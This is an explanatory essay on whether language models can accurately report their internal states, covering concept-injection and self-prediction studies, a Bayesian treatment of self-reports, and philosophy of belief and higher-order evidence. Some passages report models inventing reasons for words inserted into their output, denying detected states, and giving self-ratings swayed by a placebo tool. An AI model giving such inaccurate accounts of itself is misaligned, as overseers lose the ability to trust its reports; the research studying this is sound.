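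Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, succeeded in about 20% of runs at the best layer and strength, but choosing the best setting after trying many tends to inflate the success rate. In 100 runs without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 runs.

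The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

The experiment provides evidence only that the model detected a concept and named it. It cannot confirm the details Claude Opus 4.1 often added, such as that the thought felt like an intrusion or a whisper. The model may have taken these details from the prompt or from human descriptions of thinking.

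Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. He asked the model for a word that came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared did not have this effect. The model's claim to have meant the word therefore depended on its earlier activations.

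### From detection to answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works in open models. Certain features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress features in later layers that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Identifying the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't fully independent of his experiment.

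A separate group found a similar division with a different method. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three open models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get a clue from text it had already written.

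With an injection, the models picked the right word 44 to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. A small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, affected whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the word. When the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the later heads still held the location.

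These models were much more likely than Claude to report an injection when there was none. Llama-3.1-8B named a word in 37% of such runs on average. The hit rates are also inflated, because Zou and colleagues tested each model on 100 concepts drawn from the 300 it had handled best in earlier trials.

Sometimes a model's inner layers contain a sign of the injection but its answer does not. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its answers alone would suggest it had detected nothing.

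The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the model's last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" in the final answer rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

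A denial is therefore poor evidence that a state is absent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to deny having unusual abilities, but they haven't tested this. Their suggestion fits a result they cite from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which weakening a model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, although its false alarm rate also rose from 0% to 7.3%.

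Prompts affect accuracy too erratically to suggest a stable ability that only needs the right question. The explanation that improved Qwen's accuracy lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. Qwen did best, at 84%, when the question was vague and the prompt contained meaningless filler.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a readable concept inside a model may show only that the injected pattern is still present, not that the model has recognised it. Their success in reading concepts from Qwen's late layers also varied widely. They identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, their best result, but never recovered "cats" or "bread".

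Developers could try to train the ability. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can be trained to detect injections reliably. But the training may create a mechanism for this one task, so success afterwards is weak evidence that the models' other self-reports are accurate.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested privileged access by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which the researchers took as a sign of privileged access. But the first model could have made these predictions by working out what it would answer in each situation, without observing any of its own states.

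Song and colleagues offered another explanation, which is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. They asked models about their own linguistic judgements and found no advantage beyond what would be expected from this similarity. If so, a near-identical model would predict a model's answers about as well as the model itself does. Lindsey prefers to call such predictions "self-modelling" and to reserve "introspection" for a model's access to its present states.

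Researchers can rule out good guesses by giving a model preferences that nobody could guess. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated preference weights. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. But training might have stored a description of the weights separately from the process that makes the choices, in which case the reports would be true but not grounded in that process.

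In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses washing machines according to hidden weights for noise, price and three other features. The model was never trained to describe these weights, and for a long stretch of training it acted on preferences it couldn't describe accurately. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

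Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much each part of a small add-on network mattered for choosing and for reporting. The two sets of measurements had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that gave accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 that gave inaccurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports and choices relied on some of the same components. However, they built every accurate model on the late version of Qwen3-32B and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the extra training could account for part of the difference. The reports also concern lasting preferences, which are closer to traits than to present states.

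*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) proposes training models to answer questions with definite answers about their internals. For example, some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A researcher can ask such a model which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat", then look up the answer. In one model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries on average. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer these questions without losing other abilities. This training may not make them better at reporting doubt, which is harder to check.

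### An injected thought or just an odd one?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that existing evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, in which a model represents facts about its own states. They begin with tests in which a model must predict labels computed from its own activations.

One such test used sentences like "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Llama-3.1-8B saw some sentences with labels derived from its activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance. But the labels largely followed whether the speaker had done something wrong, which any reader can judge from the sentence. When Singh and colleagues switched to labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched the meaning, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the most common label.

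Another test asked models to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, when the prompt contained evidence for Rome. A simple classifier that saw only two of the names involved matched or beat the models. Its accuracy was 50% compared with 46% for Llama 3-70B, and 57% compared with 48% for Gemma 3-27B. Neither this test nor the previous one requires a model to have privileged access to its internal states.

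Concept injection avoids this flaw because the text is identical with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object instead that in Lindsey's runs, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same cases, so a correct answer could come from detecting either one. They added runs with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

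Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these runs too. The researchers then let the models choose a third answer, that the manipulation was in the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injected" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

The result with two answer choices is fairly weak, because neither was right for a manipulated prompt. The result with three is stronger, but the instruction to be obsessed was in plain view, and a model that can't identify it as text may have misunderstood the question. The researchers also couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, and they don't claim that models lack introspection.

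Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can count as introspection. They consider it introspective access if the change is internal and the report depends on the change without directly translating it. Their task also requires the model to identify which of ten words was affected, which it couldn't do from a general sense that something is odd. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that models can report interventions, and leave open whether a model represents its own states.

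Both sides therefore agree that some reports depend on internal disturbances that the text doesn't reveal. When these reports are accurate, they meet Comsa and Shanahan's definition. Singh and colleagues require something more, and they point out that accuracy can't establish it. A one-line program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some total passed a threshold could be right every time without monitoring anything as a state of its own.

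The tenant doesn't need that stronger kind of introspection, because a reliable warning would be useful without it. But the warning would have to be specific. If the assistant reports doubt whenever anything in the conversation is unusual, she can't conclude from its report that the letter is the problem.

### Questions that disturb the state

A model never encounters injected concepts in ordinary use. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied ordinary conversations with eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to read wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from each model's activations. After every reply, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then compared the rating with the probe's reading.

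Probe readings taken before the question were only weakly related to the models' ratings of their own states. Even for the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related, the readings explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% just after the question. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probes' readings of those states fell.

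Asking the question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to its reading at the same point after an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as far, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. The closer match between the probe and the model's rating after the question may also be partly an artefact, because the probe is then applied to the activations that produce the rating and could be detecting the number itself.

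The ratings were connected to the model's internals, however. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases. But the rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32, so a number given for happiness might largely reflect interest. These results support the causal half of Comsa and Shanahan's definition but give little support to the half about accuracy. Larger models did no better, though the study included none of the largest commercial ones.

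Szeider tested four commercial models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) on a task they couldn't complete. They had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and with each tool call they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was presented as resetting the model's "internal processing state" to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a message.

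After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, though none of them completed the task. A tool that only claimed to check the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models. When told that the soothing language was cosmetic and that ratings should reflect only results, Gemini and Grok still reported relief. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge its effect.

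The experiment held the state of the task fixed but didn't measure the model's internal state. Szeider acknowledges that the tool's description could have changed the model's processing, in which case the lower ratings might have been accurate. Similarly, a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and a patient who then reports less pain is correct. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going. If the tenant's assistant reported having no doubts just after using a tool described as "resolves uncertainty", the tenant should give that report little weight.

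### When a self-report is evidence

A self-report is evidence of a state only to the extent that it occurs more often with the state than without it. Suppose the state is present in 100 of 1,000 conversations. If the model reports the state in 20% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900, it makes 20 correct reports and 9 false ones. A report therefore raises the probability of the state from 10% to 20/29, or about 69%.

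Now suppose the model reports the state in 60% of the conversations that have it and 50% of those that don't. It catches three times as many cases, but its 60 correct reports come with 450 false ones. The probability after a report is 60/510, or about 12%. In general, if p is the probability before the report, a the rate of reports with the state, and b the rate without it, then

probability after a report = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

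The table applies this to rates from the experiments above, again starting from 10%:

| Report | Rate with the state | Rate without it | Probability after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked if anything is unusual | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen 32B, no explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Qwen 32B, with an explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% | 85% |
| Open model, tendency to refuse weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% | 49% |

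Weakening the tendency to refuse produced many more detections, but each report still leaves about an even chance that nothing happened. When a state is rare, how far a report can be trusted depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which takes many control runs to estimate. If a state is present 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1's 20% hit rate would make a report correct 69% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 43% with a rate of 3%. Lindsey's 100 control runs are too few to rule out either rate. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence, since even with a 1% false-alarm rate it lowers the probability of the state only from 10% to about 8%.

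A model's report can be good evidence of its internal state without being introspective. Suppose an assistant mentions doubt whenever a lease comes with a later letter, and also tends to spread its probability over several dates in those cases. The remark would then be evidence of the spread, but anyone who saw the letter could have predicted the spread without the remark. To test whether the remark adds anything, a researcher has to keep the text the same, as concept injection does, and compare how often the assistant mentions doubt when its probability is spread out and when it isn't.

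The rates also have to come from the same kind of state as the report being judged. Claude's success with "dust" is little evidence that its reports of doubt are accurate. If "doubt" means the probability Claude gives to another date, a developer could measure both rates, though the tenant could not. There are no rates to put into the formula for doubt as a feeling, because nobody can yet tell which answers involve that feeling and which don't.

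## Can one believe something while recognising that the evidence is inadequate?

Without her lease, the guidance page or any record of the assistant's accuracy, the tenant would know that she had nothing to settle the date, but she might still say, "I believe it's 31 March." Philosophers have asked whether she ought to believe this, and whether she can believe it while keeping in mind how little evidence she has.

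Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief* separates the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence from the claim that they ought to. If responding to evidence is part of what makes a mental state a belief, then a state that ignores evidence isn't a belief. If responding to evidence is only something beliefs ought to do, that state could still be a bad belief.

### Whether one ought to

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and becomes sincerely convinced that it is safe. The ship sinks, killing its passengers, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of their deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no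 right to his belief on the evidence he had. Clifford's rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

Clifford objects to such beliefs because of the harm they do. A belief sooner or later affects what a person does, and someone who is already convinced can't investigate fairly. Each unsupported belief also strengthens a habit of credulity, and people who are careless about what they believe encourage others to be careless about telling them the truth. These reasons are strong in the case of the ship but much weaker for a belief that there is milk in the fridge, though Clifford applies his rule to both. He does allow people to act on a probability when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief.

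The American philosopher William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence, and sometimes should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) lists his conditions: the person must be able to take each competing view seriously, the evidence must not settle the matter, the choice must be important, and declining to choose must itself amount to a choice. James was mainly concerned with religious belief.

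The encyclopedia also describes a cancer patient who reads that people who firmly believe they will survive are more likely to do so. If firm belief would raise her chance of survival from 30% to 40%, she has a good practical reason to believe that she will survive, but even if she comes to believe it, her evidence supports only a 40% chance. Clifford's rule forbids the belief, and James thought it absurd to forbid it.

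On the usual reading, James allows people to believe something even when they know that their evidence is insufficient, which requires that they be able to do so. Clifford's example of the shipowner doesn't require this, because by the time the owner believes that his ship is safe, he has talked himself out of his doubts. Jackman's *Was William James an Evidentialist?* describes another reading of James, on which he doesn't reject the demand for evidence.

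### Adler's argument that one cannot

Jonathan Adler (2002), in *Belief's Own Ethics*, argues that nobody can believe, for example, that the number of stars is even. He means that the concept of belief rules this out, just as the concept of a bachelor rules out being married, and not merely that people are unable to do it.

Adler's claim covers only full belief, which means taking something to be true without qualification, rather than thinking it probable or adopting it as a working hypothesis. It also applies only when people are fully aware of the belief, meaning that they attend to the fact that they hold it and consider why. Adler counts evidence as adequate only if it is good enough for knowledge when the other conditions for knowledge are met. This demanding standard makes the claim bolder, because people often seem to believe things that they wouldn't claim to know.

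Adler imagines someone with full awareness reasoning as follows:

1. I believe that the number of stars is even.
2. Only adequate evidence could secure this belief's claim to be true.
3. I don't have adequate evidence.
4. So I am not in a position to judge that the number is even.
5. So I don't judge that it is.
6. So I don't believe that it is.

The conclusion contradicts the starting point, so Adler infers that nobody can hold the belief while recognising the lack of evidence. He argues similarly that nobody can recognise adequate evidence for something and fail to believe it. Together these give his general thesis that, necessarily, people who attend to a belief with full awareness regard their evidence for it as adequate, and people who with full awareness regard their evidence as adequate hold the belief.

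The shipowner's behaviour fits this thesis. If he could have believed the ship was safe while still aware of his doubts, he wouldn't have needed to get rid of them. But his story shows at most that such a belief is hard to maintain, whereas Adler claims it is impossible.

### Gaps in the argument

Earl Conee, in his review *Belief's Own Ethics*, objects that the argument as written would also apply to beliefs the person isn't fully aware of, because none of its steps uses the fact of full awareness. If a lack of adequate evidence implied that the person didn't believe, then every belief anyone has ever held would have adequate evidence. Adler doesn't accept that result, which would mean that Clifford's shipowner, who believes without adequate evidence, couldn't exist.

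Conee therefore suggests that Adler may have meant a different premise, "I regard myself as lacking adequate evidence". The argument would then imply only that people who regard their evidence as inadequate don't hold the belief. This is close to what Adler wants, and it allows that the shipowner held his belief, since he had stopped regarding his evidence as inadequate.

Even with this premise, the argument has to get from "I am not in a position to judge" to "I don't judge". People often do things they are not entitled to do, such as park in a space reserved for someone else, so the argument works only if judging is different in some way. Jeff Kasser, in another review of *Belief's Own Ethics*, adds that a religious believer may claim an entitlement that doesn't come from evidence. She would then reject the premise that only evidence can secure a belief's claim to be true, without contradicting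 herself.

Adler replies that she is committed to this premise whether or not she accepts it, because she treats evidence as essential in everyday life, looking for it before she makes claims and expecting others to do the same. Kasser doubts that these habits commit her to so much. A woman who checks a car's history before buying it shows that she wants evidence about cars, but she wouldn't necessarily contradict herself by making an exception for God.

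### Faith and matters of opinion

Conee's main objection is that people knowingly believe things without adequate evidence. Many believe on faith that all suffering is ultimately justified, and they accept that they can't show it. Others hold firm views about politics, ethics or who was the greatest athlete, but call them "matters of opinion", which suggests they don't think they have enough evidence to know.

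A defender of Adler could reply that these people have some attitude other than belief. Philosophers often distinguish belief from acceptance, which is a voluntary decision to treat something as true for some purpose. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent during a trial without believing it, and perhaps faith is similar. This may be true of some religious people, but Adler himself takes believing something to mean holding it to be true. Conee points out that the faithful do at least that, and thinks that refusing to call their attitude belief would obscure the subject.

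Adler's other reply distinguishes belief from confidence. Someone who read a date in a reliable book may remember that books contain misprints. On Adler's view, this can lower her confidence without weakening the evidence that justifies her belief, so she can have doubts and still fully believe. A person who says "I could be wrong" is therefore not a counterexample. But Conee's believers go further and grant that their evidence falls short of what knowledge requires.

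Jens Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, gives a general reason to expect that people can sometimes believe something while recognising that the evidence is inadequate. Perhaps it is part of what a belief is that people are disposed to drop it when they judge the evidence inadequate. A disposition can still fail to show itself, as when a fragile glass packed in foam survives a fall. In Ziska's example, a woman called Mary realises that she lacks adequate evidence that God exists, but she continues to believe it. If Ziska is right, there is a real connection between belief and evidence, but it makes such cases unusual rather than impossible.

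### Moore's paradox

Adler also relies on how strange it sounds to admit to a belief without evidence. He models this argument on the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could easily be true, since it sometimes rains without a person believing it, and somebody else could say the same about her without sounding odd. But it sounds absurd when she says it about herself, as does "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't."

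It sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." A common explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker expresses a belief and then denies having it. McGlynn notes that philosophers have widely recognised, at least since 1988, that believing such a sentence seems as absurd as asserting it. The absurdity of believing it needs an explanation that doesn't depend on speech. Anyone who believes the whole sentence believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false, so nobody can believe the sentence and be right.

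Adler's variant is "It is raining, but I lack sufficient evidence that it is." This also sounds wrong, and Adler thinks his thesis about belief best explains why. But unlike Moore's sentence, the variant can be true when the speaker believes it. A person could believe that it is raining, believe that she lacks sufficient evidence, and be right about both. If the combination is incoherent, there must be another reason, such as a rule that believers must regard their evidence as adequate. That rule is the point in dispute, and the comparison with Moore's sentence doesn't establish it.

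McCormick, in *Conceptual Defenses of Evidentialism*, offers another explanation of why it sounds strange to say "It is raining, but I lack sufficient evidence that it is." We normally assume that other people are rational, and a fully rational person wouldn't say this. But people also have irrational beliefs, and Adler's thesis is about belief in general. On this view, the strangeness of an assertion can tell us how rational people believe, but not what it is possible to believe.

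### Beliefs that persist against one's judgement

A single counterexample would refute Adler's claim that this is impossible. He discusses a woman with anorexia who says that she believes she is overweight, although she recognises the evidence that she isn't. This case is harder for him than the example about the number of stars, because she has evidence against her belief, not just a lack of evidence for it. He answers that she doesn't hold both thoughts in "a single consciousness", because either she isn't fully aware of both or she has them at different times. He adds that if belief had no close connection to evidence, his critics would find plenty of simple counterexamples without turning to mental illness.

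McCormick agrees that there is a close connection but denies that it is unbreakable. If cases like the woman's exist, however rare, then what Adler calls full belief is only one kind of belief. Adler would also need some way to show that she isn't fully aware, other than pointing to the fact that she holds the belief. Otherwise he could dismiss any counterexample the same way, and his thesis would be safe only because of how he applies the term "full awareness".

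In McCormick's own example, a blow to the head leaves someone believing that Tom is in the bar. He doesn't know that the blow caused the belief. He can recognise that he has the belief but can find no reason for it. He might take the belief itself as a sign that he once had a reason, as people do with facts they learned long ago, such as that gold doesn't decay as other metals do. But people can usually remember having had reasons for believing such facts, even if they have forgotten what the reasons were. He can't remember having had any, and merely having the belief is hardly adequate evidence that Tom is in the bar.

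McCormick compares such cases to compulsive action, and calls a belief compelled if a person cannot give it up even though his best judgement is that he should. A person can judge that he ought to stop doing something and be unable to stop, so perhaps the same can happen with believing. The example of Tom is invented, so it can't show that anyone has been in this position. But the description contains no obvious contradiction, although Adler claims that the concept of belief rules out such cases.

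### From "cannot" to "ought not"

Adler uses his thesis to support a rule much like Clifford's, that one ought to believe something only if one has adequate reason for it. Unlike Clifford, he does not appeal to harm. He argues that if the concept of belief implies that fully aware believers regard their evidence as adequate, then belief itself requires adequate evidence.

Adler says only that people can't believe something while fully aware that their evidence for it is inadequate. They can still break the rule against believing on inadequate evidence if they don't examine their reasons or have pushed their doubts aside. The rule therefore still has a use, even though it seems problematic to say that people ought not to do what they can't do anyway.

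Conee argues that the rule doesn't follow even if the thesis is true. The thesis is about whether people *regard* their evidence as adequate, which they can do even when it is poor. It also covers only fully aware believing, and belief in general may not have the same requirements. For example, fully aware believers by definition consider why they believe, but nobody infers that all believers must do so.

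Conee also denies that people always ought to meet the demands of belief, because what someone ought to believe, all things considered, may depend on other goods. A belief that meets the demand for evidence might be so depressing that holding it would be imprudent. Meeting the demand can even conflict with the long-term goal of believing on good evidence. Conee imagines someone who takes a "joy ride" of believing on faith, suffers badly when the belief turns out false, and is careful about evidence from then on. Adler could restrict his "ought" to the standards internal to belief, which don't include a person's happiness. The rule would then cover which beliefs are defective as beliefs, but leave open whether people should ever hold a defective one.

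### If belief is weak

All of this assumes that believing something means taking it to be true without qualification. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue in *Belief is weak* (2016) that believing something, in the everyday sense, requires only thinking it likely, while asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence.

Part of their evidence is that "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds bad, while "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine. They also point to lotteries. Many philosophers think that someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning shouldn't flatly assert that her ticket will lose, but it seems reasonable for her to believe it.

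A third argument concerns negation. "I don't think she's coming" usually means "I think she's not coming". Other verbs that work this way, such as "want", seem to describe weaker states than verbs that don't, such as "need". "Believe" and "think" behave like "want", while "be certain" behaves like "need".

Roger Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, disputes each argument. "I believe" at the start of a sentence often softens a claim rather than reporting a state of mind, and "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" may sound fine for that reason alone. Intuitions about lotteries conflict, since a ticket is almost but not quite certain to lose. The argument from negation compares believing with wanting, but it is unclear what it would mean for wanting to be "weak" in the same sense, so the comparison may not support a conclusion about evidence. Clarke also finds other everyday expressions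 for belief that fail the tests for weakness. He concludes that ordinary language may have a strong notion of belief even if the words "believe" and "think" express a weak one. He accepts that this answers an objection to the strong notion but does not prove that it exists.

If Hawthorne and colleagues are right about the word "belief", the tenant's remark is easy to understand. According to *A Puzzle About Weak Belief*, which criticises their view, its defenders hold that someone can rationally believe something with low confidence. The tenant might give 31 March a probability of 45%, 30 April 30% and some other date 25%. She could then coherently say, "I believe it's 31 March, but I don't have enough evidence to know." Adler's thesis would be false as a claim about what people ordinarily call belief.

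He would also find it harder to argue from assertions to beliefs. He treats "I believe that it is raining" as another way of stating that it is raining. If assertion requires more evidence than belief does, "It is raining, but I lack sufficient evidence that it is" could be improper to assert even though each part is reasonable to believe.

A weaker version of the thesis might still be true, namely that people can't knowingly believe something when they think the evidence gives it no advantage over the alternatives. Adler's example supports only this version. Nobody has any reason to think that the number of stars is more likely to be even than odd. Someone who recognises this doesn't think "even" likely, and so shouldn't believe it in the weak sense either, which is why the example remains strange if belief is weak. The tenant's belief is consistent with this version, because she thinks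 31 March more likely than any other date.

Adler could also keep his original thesis by limiting it to full belief. This would answer many of Conee's examples about matters of opinion, since a fan who says that a certain boxer was the greatest ever may only think it likely. But Hawthorne and colleagues regard full belief as a theorist's notion, not what people ordinarily mean by "belief". If they are right, Adler can't appeal to the everyday concept to show that full belief requires adequate evidence. Weak belief also doesn't explain religious believers who hold their faith without reservation and grant that they lack adequate evidence for it. They appear to have full belief, so Adler would have to show that they aren't fully aware of that belief.

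## What should one believe after learning that one's reasoning may be faulty?

People more often learn something that casts doubt on how they judged their evidence for a belief than admit that the evidence is inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a doctor who settles on a diagnosis, after which someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Adler's thesis is that nobody can believe something while fully aware that the evidence is inadequate. This doesn't settle what the doctor should do, because she can't tell whether her evidence is inadequate.

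### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is something a person learns that takes away the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a visitor believes that a wall is red because it looks red. If the decorator tells her that he painted it white, she has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. If she learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall, she has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that her grounds support the belief. The wall could still be red, but it would look red under the lamp whatever its colour.

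In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies explains undercutting in terms of probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building has 1,000 walls and 300 are red. In ordinary light, 285 of the red walls and 35 of the others look red, so a wall that looks red has a 285/320 = 89% chance of being red. Under red lamps, all 1,000 look red, so the chance falls back to 30%.

### The pilot

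The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot called Aisha, who correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only 50% of the time.

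If Aisha saw fuel leaking from the tank, she would have a rebutting defeater. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, so learning about it seems more like learning about the red lamp. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that the two cases differ. The visitor who learns about the lamp can still accept that a red appearance usually supports the belief that a wall is red, and that she responded sensibly to it before she knew about the lamp. Aisha, by contrast, has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion and whether she reasoned from them properly. Yet since her calculation was correct, the readings may support the conclusion as well as they ever did.

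Philosophers call Aisha's readings first-order evidence because they bear on the fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on how well she has judged the readings. The altitude would have cast just as much doubt on the opposite conclusion, whereas the red lamp casts doubt only on the belief that a wall is red, not on the belief that it isn't. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to change his mind because of Aisha's altitude.

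Aisha has three main options. She can go on believing both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. She can give up both beliefs. Or she can keep her belief about the fuel while accepting that her evidence probably doesn't support it. The third option is called epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. It means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support it. Philosophers who think this can be rational are called level-splitters.

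### Reducing confidence

Most people first think that Aisha should become less confident, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. If she stayed confident, she could reason, "My readings show that I have enough fuel. That is what I concluded, so the altitude can't have affected me." This reasoning relies on the calculation that is in doubt. To rule it out, many philosophers hold that she must set the calculation aside and ask how likely a pilot in her position is to be right. That likelihood is 50%, so she should be about 50% confident that she has enough fuel.

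If Aisha reduces her confidence, she disregards good evidence. Suppose she knows that she has 50 gallons of fuel and that the flight needs 40. It follows that she has enough, at any altitude. If people ought to believe what their evidence entails, she ought to believe this, and reducing her confidence breaks a rule of rationality. Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that the most rational response to evidence of one's own malfunction can violate some epistemic ideal. He thinks Aisha should still reduce her confidence because each of her other options is worse.

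Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve. Suppose a second pilot botches the calculation and concludes that she doesn't have enough fuel. If both pilots set their reasoning aside and move to 50% confidence, the second pilot's mistake no longer seems to count against her. Christensen replies that a pilot who got every step right has still been more rational than one who got only the last step right.

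A larger worry is how much people would have to give up. Whiting points out in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that evidence of bias, wishful thinking and disagreement among equally capable people is widespread. If people had to revise every belief they couldn't independently show to be reliable, they would lose a great many, since nobody can check their moral judgement without using it. They would have to revise far fewer if they needed to do so only when they had independent reason to think they were mistaken, as Aisha does.

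### Following the evidence anyway

Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, starts from the principle that people should proportion their beliefs to their evidence. She argues that evidence can mislead people about what their evidence supports, just as it can mislead them about whether a glass contains gin or petrol. Someone's evidence can then make a claim likely while also making it likely that the claim is unlikely on that evidence. A person who follows this evidence perfectly will be akratic, believing the claim while also believing that their evidence makes it unlikely. A rule against akrasia would therefore count a perfect response to the evidence as irrational.

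Other theories of rational belief face the same problem. Almost all of them allow that a false belief can be rational, and a person can be wrong about whether a theory permits a particular belief.

Lasonen-Aarnio uses dispositions to explain why akrasia seems so bad. The fact that one's evidence doesn't support a claim is a conclusive and obvious reason not to believe it. People who disregard reasons like this usually go wrong, so doing so shows a bad disposition even on the rare occasion when it leads to the right belief, just as a footballer can show poor technique while scoring a penalty.

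She also points out that moving to the middle can create a mismatch of its own. Aisha knows that her readings strongly support one answer or the other, so if she becomes 50% confident, she knows her readings don't support that level of confidence. A defender of reducing confidence could answer that her *total* evidence, including the altitude, does support 50%. But that answer assumes the altitude can change what the evidence supports, which is what the two sides disagree about.

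### The sleepy detective

Sophie Horowitz argued against level-splitting in 2014 with the example of Sam, a police detective who works through the night on a theft. He concludes, correctly, that his evidence points to Lucy. A colleague then reminds him that his late-night reasoning is usually wrong. According to level-splitters, Sam can stay confident that Lucy is the thief while believing that his evidence probably doesn't support that conclusion.

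Horowitz points out that Sam would then have to explain how he reached a true belief without good evidence, and could only suppose that he got lucky. He might even be glad that he was tired, since with a clear head he would have followed the evidence to the wrong person. If he did the same on many nights and counted each conclusion as correct without checking it, he would build up a perfect record and decide that his late-night reasoning was reliable after all.

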